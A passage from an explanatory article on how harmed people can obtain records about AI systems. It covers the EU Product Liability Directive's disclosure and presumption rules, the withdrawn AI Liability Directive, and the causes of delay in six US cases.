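Individuals sometimes get the records. Eppink was a legal aid lawyer who happened to have time for the Idaho case. Benavides' family and Angulo had suffered such terrible harm that their claims were large enough to justify years of work. Someone with a smaller claim, such as one for a broken leg, might not find a lawyer. The family and Angulo also told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had turned down "a lot of money" in a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know what Tesla had done.

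### Europe's presumption of defect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it riskier for a company to refuse disclosure. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer that wasn't careless is still liable for harm caused by its defective product.

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. As in the US, claimants therefore need some evidence before they can see the defendant's. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can keep trade secrets confidential, for example by limiting who may read them. It can also require the defendant to present its evidence in an understandable form, so handing over a million lines of raw logs may not satisfy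 the order.

Under Article 10, the claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If the defendant fails to disclose required evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. She still has to show that the defect caused her damage, although the court will presume this too if the damage is typical of that kind of defect.

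Article 10 also covers cases so technically complex that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving them even after disclosure. She may then only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court will presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

The directive lets people claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. It doesn't cover businesses' own losses, discrimination or purely financial loss.

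That probably rules out everyone in the insurance case. The customer lost her cover, which is a financial loss. The cyclist was physically injured, but by a car. The agent's mistake only removed the insurance that would have paid him. The rejected job applicant from the previous section couldn't use the directive either. The woman whose family photographs an agent deleted could have a good claim against the agent's manufacturer, although she had almost no right to an explanation.

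She would need to choose carefully whom to sue, because Article 9 covers evidence held by the defendant. If she sued only the vendor, the developer wouldn't have to disclose its files, though she might be able to sue the developer as the maker of a defective component. If the vendor had deleted the log before she sued, a court would have to decide whether that counts as failing to disclose it.

Her access to records would also depend on national law. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own laws, and Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. If her country is late, she generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, and the older EU rules don't require companies to disclose these records. The older rules also still apply to products put on the market before that deadline. A substantial modification can make an old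 product count as new, so companies and claimants will probably argue about which software updates qualify.

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have covered more kinds of harm. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including some discrimination claims. People could have asked a court for evidence about a high-risk AI system before they sued, if the company had already refused to provide it. That could have helped the job applicant with the pleading problem. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year.

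### What delayed the answers

In the six US cases, resistance to disclosure caused more of the delay than any difficulty in interpreting AI.

| Case | Resistance to disclosure | Other causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Houston teachers | SAS kept its method secret even from the district that paid for it | Checking one score required data about many other teachers and pupils |
| *K.W. v. Armstrong* (Idaho) | The state and two publishers of assessments fought to keep material secret | Bad data, poor documentation and the state's decision to postpone the new system |
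| *Lokken* | UnitedHealth tried to limit discovery to the named patients and to later years | Disputes over which claims could proceed, and an agreed extension |
| *Mobley* | Workday's production was slow or incomplete, according to the claimants | The claimants' own lawyers |
| *Benavides* | Tesla said that a file it had received didn't exist | A format that outsiders struggled to read |
| OpenAI copyright case | OpenAI opposed the order for the logs, asked the judge to reconsider and then appealed | Real privacy concerns and the work of removing personal details |

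The resistance wasn't always improper. UnitedHealth won some of its objections, and the judge in *Benavides* didn't find that Tesla had acted deliberately. Some of the technical problems were real, particularly in Idaho, where the claimants had the formulas for years before a court ruled on them. But an expert with enough time could understand a spreadsheet, and no technical limit kept the agency from documenting its work.

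These cases are a poor guide to how often each kind of obstacle occurs. Lawyers choose cases they think they can prove, so they may turn away people whose injuries even a full log couldn't explain. Companies that hand over their records promptly rarely appear in rulings about disclosure. Both patterns make companies' resistance look more common than it is. Confidential settlements make it look less common, because a company that pays to keep a damaging log out of court leaves no ruling.

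The systems in the six cases also differ from today's agents. Idaho used a spreadsheet and Houston a statistical model, and none of the cases required an expert to explain why an agent built on a large language model took a particular action. In a case about the cancelled policy, the cyclist could face the same resistance, and the records he eventually obtained could still be missing part of the answer.
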